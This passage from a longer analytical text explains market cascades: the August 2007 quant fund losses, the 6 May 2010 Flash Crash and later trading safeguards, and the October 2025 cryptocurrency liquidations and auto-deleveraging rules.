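Wednesday was much worse. Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy what others are selling and sell what they are buying. Theirs traded every five minutes and earned an average of 0.04% per five minutes on 3 August, but lost 0.19% on Wednesday. They suspect that many real market makers cut back that day, which would have left fewer buyers for the stocks that funds were selling. By then hedge funds did much of the market making, and unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading. Automated buyers also withdrew in the Flash Crash of 2010. MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007) describes how some 200 quantitative specialists gathered at the headquarters of the bank Merrill Lynch after the market closed on Wednesday.

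Much of Thursday's loss probably came from the funds' own efforts to protect themselves. After two bad days, managers cut their positions, some by choice and others because they had reached limits set by their lenders. Khandani and Lo call these cuts both prudent and disastrous. By the close, the strategy at 8:1 leverage had lost a quarter of its capital in three days.

Friday reversed most of the damage, but only for funds that still had their positions. The figures in the table compound to a loss of 5.5% for a fund that kept its leverage at 8:1 all week, about 15% for one that halved its positions on Thursday evening, and about 24% for one that sold everything then. Holding on looks wise only in hindsight, since another day like Thursday would have brought the first fund's loss to about a third.

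### The case for a forced sale

Khandani and Lo believe that the first losses came from the rapid sale of one or more large market-neutral portfolios, probably by a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that needed cash after losses on mortgages. They have not seen the trades, so their case is circumstantial, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

The pattern of the losses is good evidence that somebody was selling a portfolio of this type. The simulated strategy loses heavily only if price moves continue across many stocks at once, and no news on Tuesday or Wednesday explained such moves. The losses were also largest among the stocks that such funds trade most. When Khandani and Lo sorted the stocks into ten groups by company size, the strategy lost 9.3% over the three days in the fourth-smallest group, but only 3.5% among the largest companies, where such funds can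 make little profit. It gained 2.5% among the smallest, which are hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound suggests that the selling itself had moved prices. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices should have stayed down.

In the sequel, Khandani and Lo ranked stocks on five well-known criteria, such as recent price gains and the ratio of a company's book value to its share price. In early August these rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between stocks, compared with less than 5% at any time before July. They also estimate that a trade of a given size moved prices 50% more on 26 July than on 2 July. By their formula, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July, but the gap between these amounts is so large because the formula uses the logarithm of the trade's size.

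The evidence that the sale was *forced* is weaker. It rests mostly on the speed of the losses and their timing, a few days after the end of July, when funds were adding up that month's losses on credit investments. Khandani and Lo accept that several managers may have decided to reduce their risk without realizing how many others held the same stocks. In their first paper they wrote that people in the industry already knew the answer, but a year later they doubted that even the participants saw the whole picture.

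Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, also treats the event as a rush to sell. He tracked a different market-neutral strategy for shares of large American companies from 3 to 14 August and compared its returns with the price path from a model in which everyone sells at once. His work supports the general explanation but doesn't identify the first seller either.

### Similar positions without copying

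The funds made similar bets, although each firm had written its own code and guarded its models closely, and there is no sign that they copied each other. Their builders had studied the same price histories and company accounts, which contain patterns such as the tendency of cheap stocks to do well over time. Many funds also used risk software from the same few suppliers, including MSCI Barra and Northfield. Khandani and Lo argue that this made similar bets almost inevitable, and the result was close to a monoculture.

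A thought experiment illustrates that a fund's losses depend on how far its portfolio overlaps with the one being sold, and hardly at all on the quality of its models. In it, many funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one large fund has to close its positions quickly, the odd stocks fall, the even stocks rise, and all the other funds lose money. An investor who owns only stocks with prime identification numbers also loses money, because nearly all primes are odd.

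The losses cascaded through the funds' shared holdings because a sale by one fund changed the prices of positions the others also held. Without such sales, similar positions would not have caused any losses.

The same arrangement hid the event from anyone watching the market as a whole. A fund that closes $100 million of positions on each side sells $100 million of some stocks and buys $100 million of others, and the effects on a broad index roughly cancel out. The S&P 500 did fall on Thursday, but other news came out that day, including that the bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments.

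To explain why this had not happened before, Khandani and Lo compare 2007 with August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing. They report that the 1998 crisis had little or no effect on their strategy, and suggest that fewer funds then combined credit with stocks, less money followed such strategies, and leverage was lower. The growth in money and borrowing is a plausible cause, but 1998 was not as calm as they suggest. Their table shows that the strategy lost 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.59% the next day, more than it gained in the rebound of 2007.

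### Twenty-five standard deviations

David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if daily results followed the bell curve, as many risk models assume. A loss of at least five standard deviations would be expected about once in 14,000 years. The expected interval is far longer than the age of the universe for a loss of eight standard deviations, and about 10<sup>135</sup> years for a loss of 25. They conclude that Goldman was either extraordinarily unlucky or incompetent.

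When losses are this improbable under a model, the sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the general argument using Long-Term Capital Management, two of whose partners blamed a ten-standard-deviation event for the fund's losses. Suppose an analyst initially favors the bell curve by a million to one. The bell curve gives such an event a chance of less than one in 10<sup>23</sup>, while the only alternative gives it a chance of one in a billion. By Bayes' rule, a single such event should leave the analyst favoring the alternative by more than 100 million to one.

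An obvious defense is that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are much more common than the bell curve implies. Under one common fat-tailed curve, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues are therefore too quick to dismiss this defense in a footnote, on the ground that even a chance 10<sup>100</sup> times as high would still be negligible. Their other point, that Viniar spoke of several days in a row, is stronger. Even under the fat-tailed curve, two such days in succession should happen only once in about 20 million years if each day is independent of the last. In August 2007 the days were clearly not independent, because one day's losses caused the next day's sales.

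The number of standard deviations also depends on which years the modeler uses. Khandani and Lo's strategy lost 2.86% on its worst day. In 2006 the standard deviation of its daily returns was 0.52%, which makes the loss 5.5 standard deviations. If returns followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 200,000 years. In 2000 the standard deviation was 1.68%, so the same loss would have been 1.7 standard deviations and would be expected about 11 times a year.

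The strategy's daily return was outside the range of the calm recent years but within the range of its whole history. The change since 2000 was in the funds' leverage. Khandani and Lo point out that strategies of this kind tend to smooth out price movements, which lowers the funds' own estimates of risk and helps justify more borrowing.

*WARNING* (2010), a later paper that Lo co-wrote, argues that a longer history would have done little to explain the losses, because markets keep changing. Managers could at least have learned from a longer history that swings of this size were possible, but no price history would have shown them how much money was in the same positions. The analyst Rothman, whom Khandani and Lo quote, wrote soon afterwards that the risk models were "not calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class". Like the German solar switches, the models worked only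 while an assumption about other agents held.

### Automation and the end of the losses

Computers chose and placed most of the trades. Khandani and Lo consider it nearly impossible to run a strategy with thousands of stocks and daily changes without them. It is much less clear how automatically the funds cut their positions. Some funds had rules for doing so after a loss, and lenders had limits, but managers also made their own decisions and had whole nights to make them. Because people had time to step in, the coupling was looser than in a power grid. Many used that time to sell, because no manager could see the others' positions or count on the others to hold theirs.

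Khandani and Lo offer two explanations for the rebound, and both may be right. The funds may have finished selling by Thursday evening, or new investors may have noticed that the prices made no sense and started to buy. In the sequel's simulation, an investor who took positions based on Wednesday's or Thursday's price moves earned more than 8% in five days, without extra borrowing. The shares' public prices probably helped, because buyers could see how far they had moved. Khandani and Lo suspect that with assets that rarely trade, the losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower.

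## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. The steepest part of the crash lasted less than five minutes, compared with three days for the losses of August 2007.

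The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two American regulators, the CFTC, which oversees futures markets, and the SEC, which oversees share trading.

### Order books and market depth

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. When someone wants to sell immediately, the exchange matches the sale with the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on. Market depth is the quantity waiting in the book. Much of it comes from market makers, who try to buy for slightly less than they sell for and avoid holding much for long.

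The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 at the time. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 index points. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price in early May 2010. With 500 contracts at every step, a sale of 1,000 uses up two steps and lowers the price by half a point, or about 0.05%. With only 5 at every step, the same sale uses up 200 steps and lowers the price by 50 points, or about 4.5%.

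The E-mini had no official market makers, so no firm had a duty to keep offering to buy.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. (VPIN, a proposed warning measure based on the flow of orders, was also unusually high, according to its inventors.) The CFTC and SEC staff describe what followed:

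- 2:32: A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- 2:32 to 2:41: High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the futures and sold the matching shares.
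- 2:41 to 2:44: The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell by about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: These firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7%. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders were left, under 1% of the morning's depth.
- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds.
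- 2:45:33: Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
- 2:45 to 3:00: Many individual shares kept falling, a few of them almost to zero.
- 3:08: The E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

The safeguard, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market reopens with an auction. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for programs that respond within milliseconds. Buyers could place orders without the risk of buying immediately in a falling market, and high-frequency traders could not pass contracts around. The low came at the moment of the pause, which is strong evidence that the pause helped. Still, this is a single case, and buyers might have arrived by then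 anyway.

### Why the program sold faster as trouble grew

Tying sales to volume is usually sensible because a large order is easier to absorb when many people are trading. The rule relies on volume being a good guide to how much others are willing to buy and hold, which it stopped being on 6 May.

In the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts traded per minute during stock market hours. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed around 2 hours and 20 minutes to finish. It took about 20 minutes. Earlier in the year, the same company had sold a similar quantity using a mix of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

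Part of the extra volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that this sped up the program. Suppose that other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program's rate settles at *S* contracts a minute, then

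*S* = 0.09(*B* + *mS*), so *S* = 0.09*B*/(1 − 0.09*m*).

This is the formula *s*/(1 − *g*) again, with *g* equal to 0.09*m*. If *B* is 10,000 and each contract changes hands once, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells about 1,640, and if ten times, 9,000. When *m* is above about 11, the rate has no upper limit in the model. These values of *m* are only illustrations, since traders were also passing around contracts from other sellers.

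The timing limits how much this loop can explain. The program based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume, so most of the extra sales prompted by the frantic trading at 2:45:13 came after the pause, when the price was rising. The surge in volume in the minutes before is more likely to have added to the fall.

### How the buyers disappeared together

The arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. The regulators' staff describe a second shortage of buyers, in shares, that started at about 2:45, as the futures market began to recover.

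Many firms that normally offered to buy shares had programs that paused automatically after unusually large price moves so that people could investigate. A sudden fall might be the result of a faulty data feed, or the firm might be close to its loss limit. Exchanges might also later cancel trades at extreme prices. If a firm had bought one share and sold another as a hedge, a cancellation could leave it with only half of the position.

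Suppose 20 firms each supply a twentieth of the buy orders for a share, and each pauses after a 5% fall in its price. If one firm pauses because of an internal fault, 95% of the buy orders remain, but if the price falls by 5%, all 20 pause and none remain. In practice the thresholds varied, but each withdrawal left fewer orders in the book and helped the price reach the next firm's threshold. Some firms kept trading but bought less or offered lower prices. Others switched to manual trading and could not keep up.

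Trading firms normally fill most small investors' orders from their own holdings. That afternoon many of these firms sent the orders to the exchanges instead, which added to the flow of sales. Some were stop-loss orders to sell at whatever price was available.

For some shares, the only remaining buy orders were stub quotes, at prices such as one cent. Market makers posted these because they were required to quote a price at all times, and never expected anyone to trade at them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for a cent. There were also stub quotes on the selling side, at very high prices, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000.

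A pause at a single exchange did not help much. The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in a share after a sharp move. It took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for Accenture at 2:46:10. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that both shares continued to fall as brokers sent orders to other venues, which possibly had fewer buyers. CME Group had an interest in blaming the stock market, but the comparison with the E-mini is informative because the E-mini traded only at CME, so nobody could sell it elsewhere when CME paused it.

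That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. For a share last priced at $40, the lower cut-off was $16, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold it for $17 did not get it back. By the regulators' final count, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, although over 98% of the shares traded during those 20 minutes had changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Because the exchanges chose the cut-off afterwards, firms deciding whether to buy at 2:47 could not have known which purchases would be cancelled.

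### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which included codes for the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers classed accounts as go-betweens if they traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, had end-of-day positions averaging no more than 5% of their trading volume, and stayed close to those positions throughout the day. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behavior before the crash, so unusual trading on 6 May did not change an account's group.

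The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash, but never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, even on 6 May. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. That was far more than the two groups had shown they could hold, although three days is a short record to judge by. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of the excess.

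Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the Market Makers and High Frequency Traders changed their behavior during the crash. For every second of the four days, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it. The relationship changed significantly for the Market Makers during the crash, but stayed about the same for the High Frequency Traders while prices were falling. The High Frequency Traders bought at first and then sold, as they did every day, because they hold contracts only briefly.

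The fast traders also tended to trade just ahead of price changes, unlike traditional market makers. On the first three days they made 34% of the purchases that accepted an existing offer to sell, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose and only 15% of the first ones afterward. This fits a strategy of accepting offers that slower traders have not yet updated.

The finding that high-frequency traders did not change their behavior is a weak defense of high-frequency trading, though it has sometimes been used as one. Selling soon after buying is harmless when longer-term buyers arrive within seconds, but on 6 May they did not, and the same rule put 2,000 more contracts on the market at the worst time. The test also covers only about 13 minutes of falling prices, so it could easily miss a change in the last few seconds. Because the data contain only completed trades, they cannot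 show who reduced market depth by cancelling offers to buy.

In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The published version describes how holdings and prices moved together without claiming that one caused the other.

### The dispute over causes

The CFTC and SEC staff traced the crash to the mutual fund company's sale in a market already short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures seem to support this. By the time of the pause, the company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, almost exactly the amount by which longer-term traders' sales exceeded their purchases. However, the regulators' report relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the two sources are not independent. Other longer-term traders sold more than 40,000 contracts during the same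 minutes, and subtracting most of those sales would also remove the excess.

A stronger objection to blaming the sale alone is that the program sold its other 40,000 or so contracts after the low, while the price was rising. Its sales were also only 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts that CME Group counted that day. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The sale may well have been necessary for the crash, but it would not have caused one without the lack of depth and the reactions of other traders. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, similarly concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit".

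In 2015 American authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash he had kept sell orders worth up to about $200 million in the E-mini order book for over two hours, and at times they made up more than a fifth of all the sell orders there. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

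Despite his guilt, his orders seem to have played at most a minor part in the crash of a market already under strain. False sell orders could have discouraged buyers and made the order book more lopsided, but at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, he switched off the program that placed them. He also used similar methods on many other days without a crash, which weakens the case that they caused this one. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention spoofing.

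The data company Nanex put much of the blame on delays in the public price feed, which was showing old quotes from the New York Stock Exchange for some shares. The delays did occur, but the regulators' staff concluded that they did not set off the crash, partly because many of the fastest firms got their prices directly from the exchanges. The delays may still have made things worse, since a firm had a reason to pause trading if the public feed disagreed with its direct feed.

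Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, propose that the links between markets broke. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in all the others. If they stop, the seller has to rely on the buyers in that market alone. The best evidence for this, described in an INSEAD Knowledge article, is that the shares whose prices first drifted apart across venues were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that how widely trading was split among venues helps explain the extreme price moves. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and a pause by arbitrageurs could be a result of the turmoil as well as a cause.

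The usual advice to loosen coupling has a drawback here. The links between the markets spread the selling from futures to shares, but they also gave the seller access to more buyers, much as sharing losses protects a group of banks up to a point.

### Price bands and their record

Regulators first extended trading pauses, which had applied to only one venue, to all venues. From June 2010, if any S&P 500 share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Regulators also set clearer rules for cancelling trades and, from December, banned stub quotes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee made 14 recommendations, including keeping the pauses in a modified form.

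In 2013 price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, began to replace the first pauses. They stop a share from trading more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very low-priced shares and at certain times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the sale of Accenture shares for a cent, because the exchanges would have rejected any trade much below $38. But the bands only limit how fast a price can fall, so it can still fall a long way in stages.

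The first severe test came on Monday, 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which trade like a company's shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it. One Vanguard fund fell 32% while its holdings fell only about 9%.

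The bands prevented absurd prices like those of 2010, but they also hindered the recovery. When a fund reopened at a price that was far too low, the new band was centered on that price, so buyers who tried to push it back up triggered another pause. Trading in some funds paused several times in an hour. Exchanges later changed their rules so that a share's main exchange restarts trading with an auction. If buyers and sellers cannot be matched, the exchange widens the range of acceptable prices step by step. Other venues wait for the auction to finish.

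A separate rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close. It took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on 16 March the index still closed 12% down. The five-second pause in 2010 had worked on a fall that was mostly due to a temporary lack of buyers, whereas in 2020 investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less. (China dropped its own market-wide pause within a week of introducing it in January 2016.)

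On 3 June 2024 the price bands failed. All New York Stock Exchange shares depend on one data system to calculate and publish their bands, and a fault in that system, apparently caused by new software, led to mistaken trading pauses in about 40 securities. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had been trading at over $600,000 each, sold for $185.10. The exchange cancelled those trades, and the data system's operators went back to the older software.

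## The cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. In roughly a day, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, the largest such liquidation on record in dollars. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points out that crypto markets have nothing like the automatic trading pauses that American stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash. The exchanges' last resort is automatic deleveraging, in which an exchange closes profitable traders' positions when the losing traders' collateral has run out.

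### Perpetual futures and forced liquidation

Most of the positions were perpetual futures, which are bets on the price of a cryptocurrency. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short one gains when it falls. Perpetuals lack the expiry date that ties an ordinary future's price to that of the asset, so exchanges keep the two prices close through funding, a regular payment between traders. Longs pay shorts when the perpetual is more expensive than the asset, and shorts pay longs when it is cheaper. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) reports that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125:1, compared with about 10:1 to 15:1 for stock index futures in Chicago.

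Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as margin, the collateral for the position, and goes long on 100 coins at $100 each. The position is worth $10,000, a leverage of 10:1. Each 1% fall in the price costs the trader $100, so a 10% fall wipes out the margin. The exchange's program starts a forced liquidation slightly before that, for example after a 9% fall, when $100 of margin is left. If it sells the coins for $90 or more each, the margin covers the loss. If buyers are scarce and it gets only $88 each, the loss is $1,200, which exceeds the margin by $200.

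Every long position has a matching short, so someone is owed that $200. Exchanges cover such gaps with insurance funds, which they build up mainly from fees. If the fund is not enough, the exchange can pick a trader with a profitable short and close that short against the failed long at $90, the price at which the loser's margin ran out. A trader who shorted 100 coins at $100 then makes $1,000 instead of the $1,200 they would have made at the market price, and the difference covers the gap. Unlike a forced sale, this needs no buyer and does not push the price down, but the trader loses the position as well as the $200.

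Most exchanges choose among the winners using a queue ranked by percentage profit multiplied by leverage. The exchange BitMEX introduced this formula by 2016, and Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetuals takes place on exchanges that use it.

### From the tariff announcement to the fall of USDe

Traders had borrowed heavily, mostly to bet on rising prices. According to FTI Consulting, the annual funding rate that traders making this bet paid had climbed from about 10% to nearly 30% by 6 October. The data company Amberdata counted $146 billion of open interest (the total value of outstanding positions) early on the afternoon of 10 October.

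Accounts differ on when the tariff news came. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* gives 20:50 UTC. (Galaxy, an investment firm, has a stake in two of the exchanges involved, Binance and Hyperliquid.) Amberdata gives 14:57 and asks why the worst liquidations started almost six hours later. There were probably two pieces of news. The S&P 500 lost 2.7% that day, and New York's stock market closes at 20:00 UTC in October, so news at 20:50 cannot explain that fall.

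The following timeline, in UTC, combines Galaxy's and Amberdata's with the times that Binance gave, as reported in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) and by MEXC, another exchange:

- 20:50: Trump posted the 100% tariff threat. Prices fell within minutes, and market makers cut back.
- 21:15: Forced liquidations peaked at $3.2 billion in a single minute.
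- 21:16 to 21:27: Hyperliquid, whose trades are public, went through about 16 rounds of automatic deleveraging.
- 21:18: Binance, the largest exchange, began to have trouble with transfers between accounts, as traffic reached 5 to 10 times its normal level. Some users saw a balance of zero.
- 21:20 to 21:21: Prices across the market reached their lowest point.
- 21:36: On Binance, three tokens that normally track other assets began to fall far below them.
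- 21:42 to 21:51: One of the three, USDe, which is supposed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents.
- After 21:51: Liquidations slowed and the tokens began to recover.

Programs that carry out forced liquidations need buyers near the current price. Amberdata found that traders had $104 million of orders waiting within 0.5% of the price of bitcoin perpetuals at the start of its data, but only $1.2 million by 21:44. Bitcoin fell by as much as 15%, while several smaller coins fell by 60% to 70%, enough to wipe out even a trader with 2:1 leverage. The forced sales set off the liquidity spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen described, but it ran in minutes because programs acted in place of lenders and managers.

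### How much was liquidated

Published liquidation totals range from $2 billion to almost $20 billion, mainly because they cover different exchanges and periods. The highest figure in the table comes from the data site CoinGlass, as cited in a Blockworks newsletter.

| Forced liquidations | Period | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.2 billion | About 24 hours | Many exchanges | Blockworks |
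| $9.9 billion | 14 hours | Nine exchanges | Amberdata |
| $6.9 billion | 40 minutes from 20:50 | Nine exchanges | Amberdata |
| $2.1 billion | 12 minutes from 21:16 | Hyperliquid | Chitra |

These totals measure the size of the liquidated positions, not traders' losses. In the example above, the exchange liquidates a position of about $9,000 and the trader loses at most $1,000. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* suggests that the totals may also be too low.

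Open interest is a better measure of the event's scale than the value of all cryptocurrencies, because most coins were not backing any loans. Galaxy notes that the $19 billion in liquidations was about 0.45% of that total value. Amberdata's figures put forced liquidations at about 7% of open interest and show open interest falling by a quarter in 12 hours, partly because prices fell and some traders chose to close their positions.

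### Collateral valued at a price that its own sale moved

The company Ethena backs USDe with cryptocurrency and short futures of about the same size, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. Binance accepted USDe as collateral and valued it mainly by its price in Binance's own market. That market had only tens of millions of dollars of liquidity, while decentralized exchanges had hundreds of millions, according to Cryptonewz (2025). When USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance, it was around 92 cents on the exchange Bybit and within a cent of its normal price on Curve.

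Suppose a trader has 1,000 USDe as collateral for a position that requires at least $800. If USDe falls to 79 cents, the exchange liquidates the account, even if the position itself has lost nothing. Its program sells the USDe, which might push the price down to 75 cents, below the next trader's limit. FTI Consulting writes that thousands of accounts crossed their limits because of the local price. This was a common-mode failure because the accounts all depended on the same thin market, and it fed a cascade because each liquidation lowered the price for the rest.

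Some traders may have greatly increased their exposure to USDe by borrowing. The Defiant's *Who's Responsible for 10/10?* reports a claim by Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, that a Binance promotion offering 12% a year on USDe led users to borrow against it, buy more USDe with the loan, and repeat. If an exchange lends 80% of the collateral's value, $1,000 can become 1,000 + 800 + 640 + … = 5,000 USDe, with debts of $4,000. If USDe then falls to 80 cents, the trader has nothing left.

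*Is Binance to Blame?* roughly estimates that sales of $60 million to $90 million of USDe caused $500 million to $1 billion of forced liquidations on Binance. That is many times the value of the sales, but even the upper figure is only about 5% of the day's total liquidations.

The other two tokens, wBETH and BNSOL, represent ether and SOL coins that their owners have locked up to earn interest. Their prices fell 80% or 90% below the value of those coins. Binance had been preparing to value all three tokens by what holders could redeem them for, but had not finished. After the crash, it added redemption values to its price index and set a minimum price for USDe.

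Galaxy objects that using redemption values only exchanges one risk for another. If an issuer cannot redeem its tokens, the exchange will keep accepting bad collateral at full price. FTI Consulting's suggestion, to combine prices from several exchanges and give more weight to those with more liquidity, looks better. A shortage of buyers on one exchange would have little effect on the combined price, but a general loss of confidence would still lower it. Outside prices can also cause problems, however. In July 2026, liquidations of a perpetual contract on shares in the chipmaker SK Hynix reached $59 million within minutes on Hyperliquid, and the contract's operator began to review its assumptions about external markets, according to Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*.

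### Hedged traders left with one side

Market makers and other professionals often own a coin and short the same amount of it. With $1 million on each side, a 10% fall costs them $100,000 on the coins and earns them $100,000 on the short. Automatic deleveraging spares the market a forced sale, but if the exchange uses it to close their short, they are left with $1 million of coins in a falling market. They can sell the coins or open a new short, either of which adds to the selling, or they can wait and risk losing another $100,000 for every further 10% fall. They also have good reason to stop offering to buy.

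There is decent evidence that exchanges closed some traders' winning positions, but little on how much this mattered. FTI Consulting reports that exchanges reduced or closed some of the best-hedged shorts, and Blockworks quotes a complaint that Hyperliquid closed positions with leverage of only 1.2:1. 10x Research's *Did Binance Just Socialize Hundreds of Millions in Losses* (2025) infers heavy deleveraging on Binance from the fact that long positions made up only 59% of liquidations there, compared with over 90% on other exchanges, but this evidence is indirect. According to Bitcoin Sistemi's *Binance's Insurance Fund Was Active During Yesterday's Crash* (2025), Binance's shared insurance fund for contracts on bitcoin, ether and its own coin still had $1.04 billion of its original $1.23 billion afterward, so if Binance did close many winning positions, it was not because that fund had run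 out.

Amberdata also found that funding rates on different exchanges diverged by as much as 2.5 percentage points. Traders normally profit from such gaps by taking opposite positions on two exchanges. They may have stopped because they could no longer trust both positions to stay open, but slow transfers and a lack of buyers could also have stopped them.

### The search for a better rule

Chitra's paper, first released in December 2025, is the first formal analysis of automatic deleveraging. Its main result is that, under certain assumptions, no fixed rule can keep an exchange solvent, treat winners fairly and preserve the exchange's revenue. An exchange that takes a lot from its winners may lose its best customers, while one that builds a larger insurance fund gives up income. An exchange that does neither risks running short of money.

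This trade-off is plausible, but the proof uses a strange measure of fairness: the largest profit any trader has left, divided by the total shortfall that winners have to cover. As an exchange grows, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of traders, while the largest single profit usually grows more slowly. If that profit grows with the square root of the number of traders, an exchange with 100 times as many traders has 100 times the shortfall but only 10 times the largest profit, so the ratio falls to a tenth. Chitra concludes that exchanges cannot outgrow the problem, but the ratio would fall just as fast if the exchange took nothing from its most successful trader.

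The result also applies only if shortfalls are, on average, larger than what an exchange can afford to set aside from fees. Chitra argues that 10 October met this condition because losing accounts on Hyperliquid were $100 million short, at least 400 times what the exchange could have set aside from fees in those minutes. Insurance funds build up over months or years, so a comparison with minutes of fees is weak evidence, and Chitra calls it only a plausibility check.

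Chitra's comparison of specific rules is more useful. In one example, three traders have profits of 8, 4 and 0.5, and the exchange needs 7.5. A queue that happens to start with the second trader takes all 4 from that trader and 3.5 from the first, leaving 4.5, 0 and 0.5. A proportional rule takes 60% from each, leaving 3.2, 1.6 and 0.2. Chitra proves that the proportional rule is the only one that keeps traders in the same order by profit, gives them nothing to gain by splitting their accounts, and works the same way at any scale. Its drawback is that cautious traders pay for reckless ones and may leave.

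Chitra first estimated the harm on Hyperliquid at about $650 million. Critics pointed out that traders get their collateral back when an exchange closes their position. The revised paper counts only lost profits and puts the excess at $45 million to $52 million. By this estimate, winners gave up $60 million when only $15 million was necessary. The $15 million figure is open to question because the losing accounts were $100 million short.

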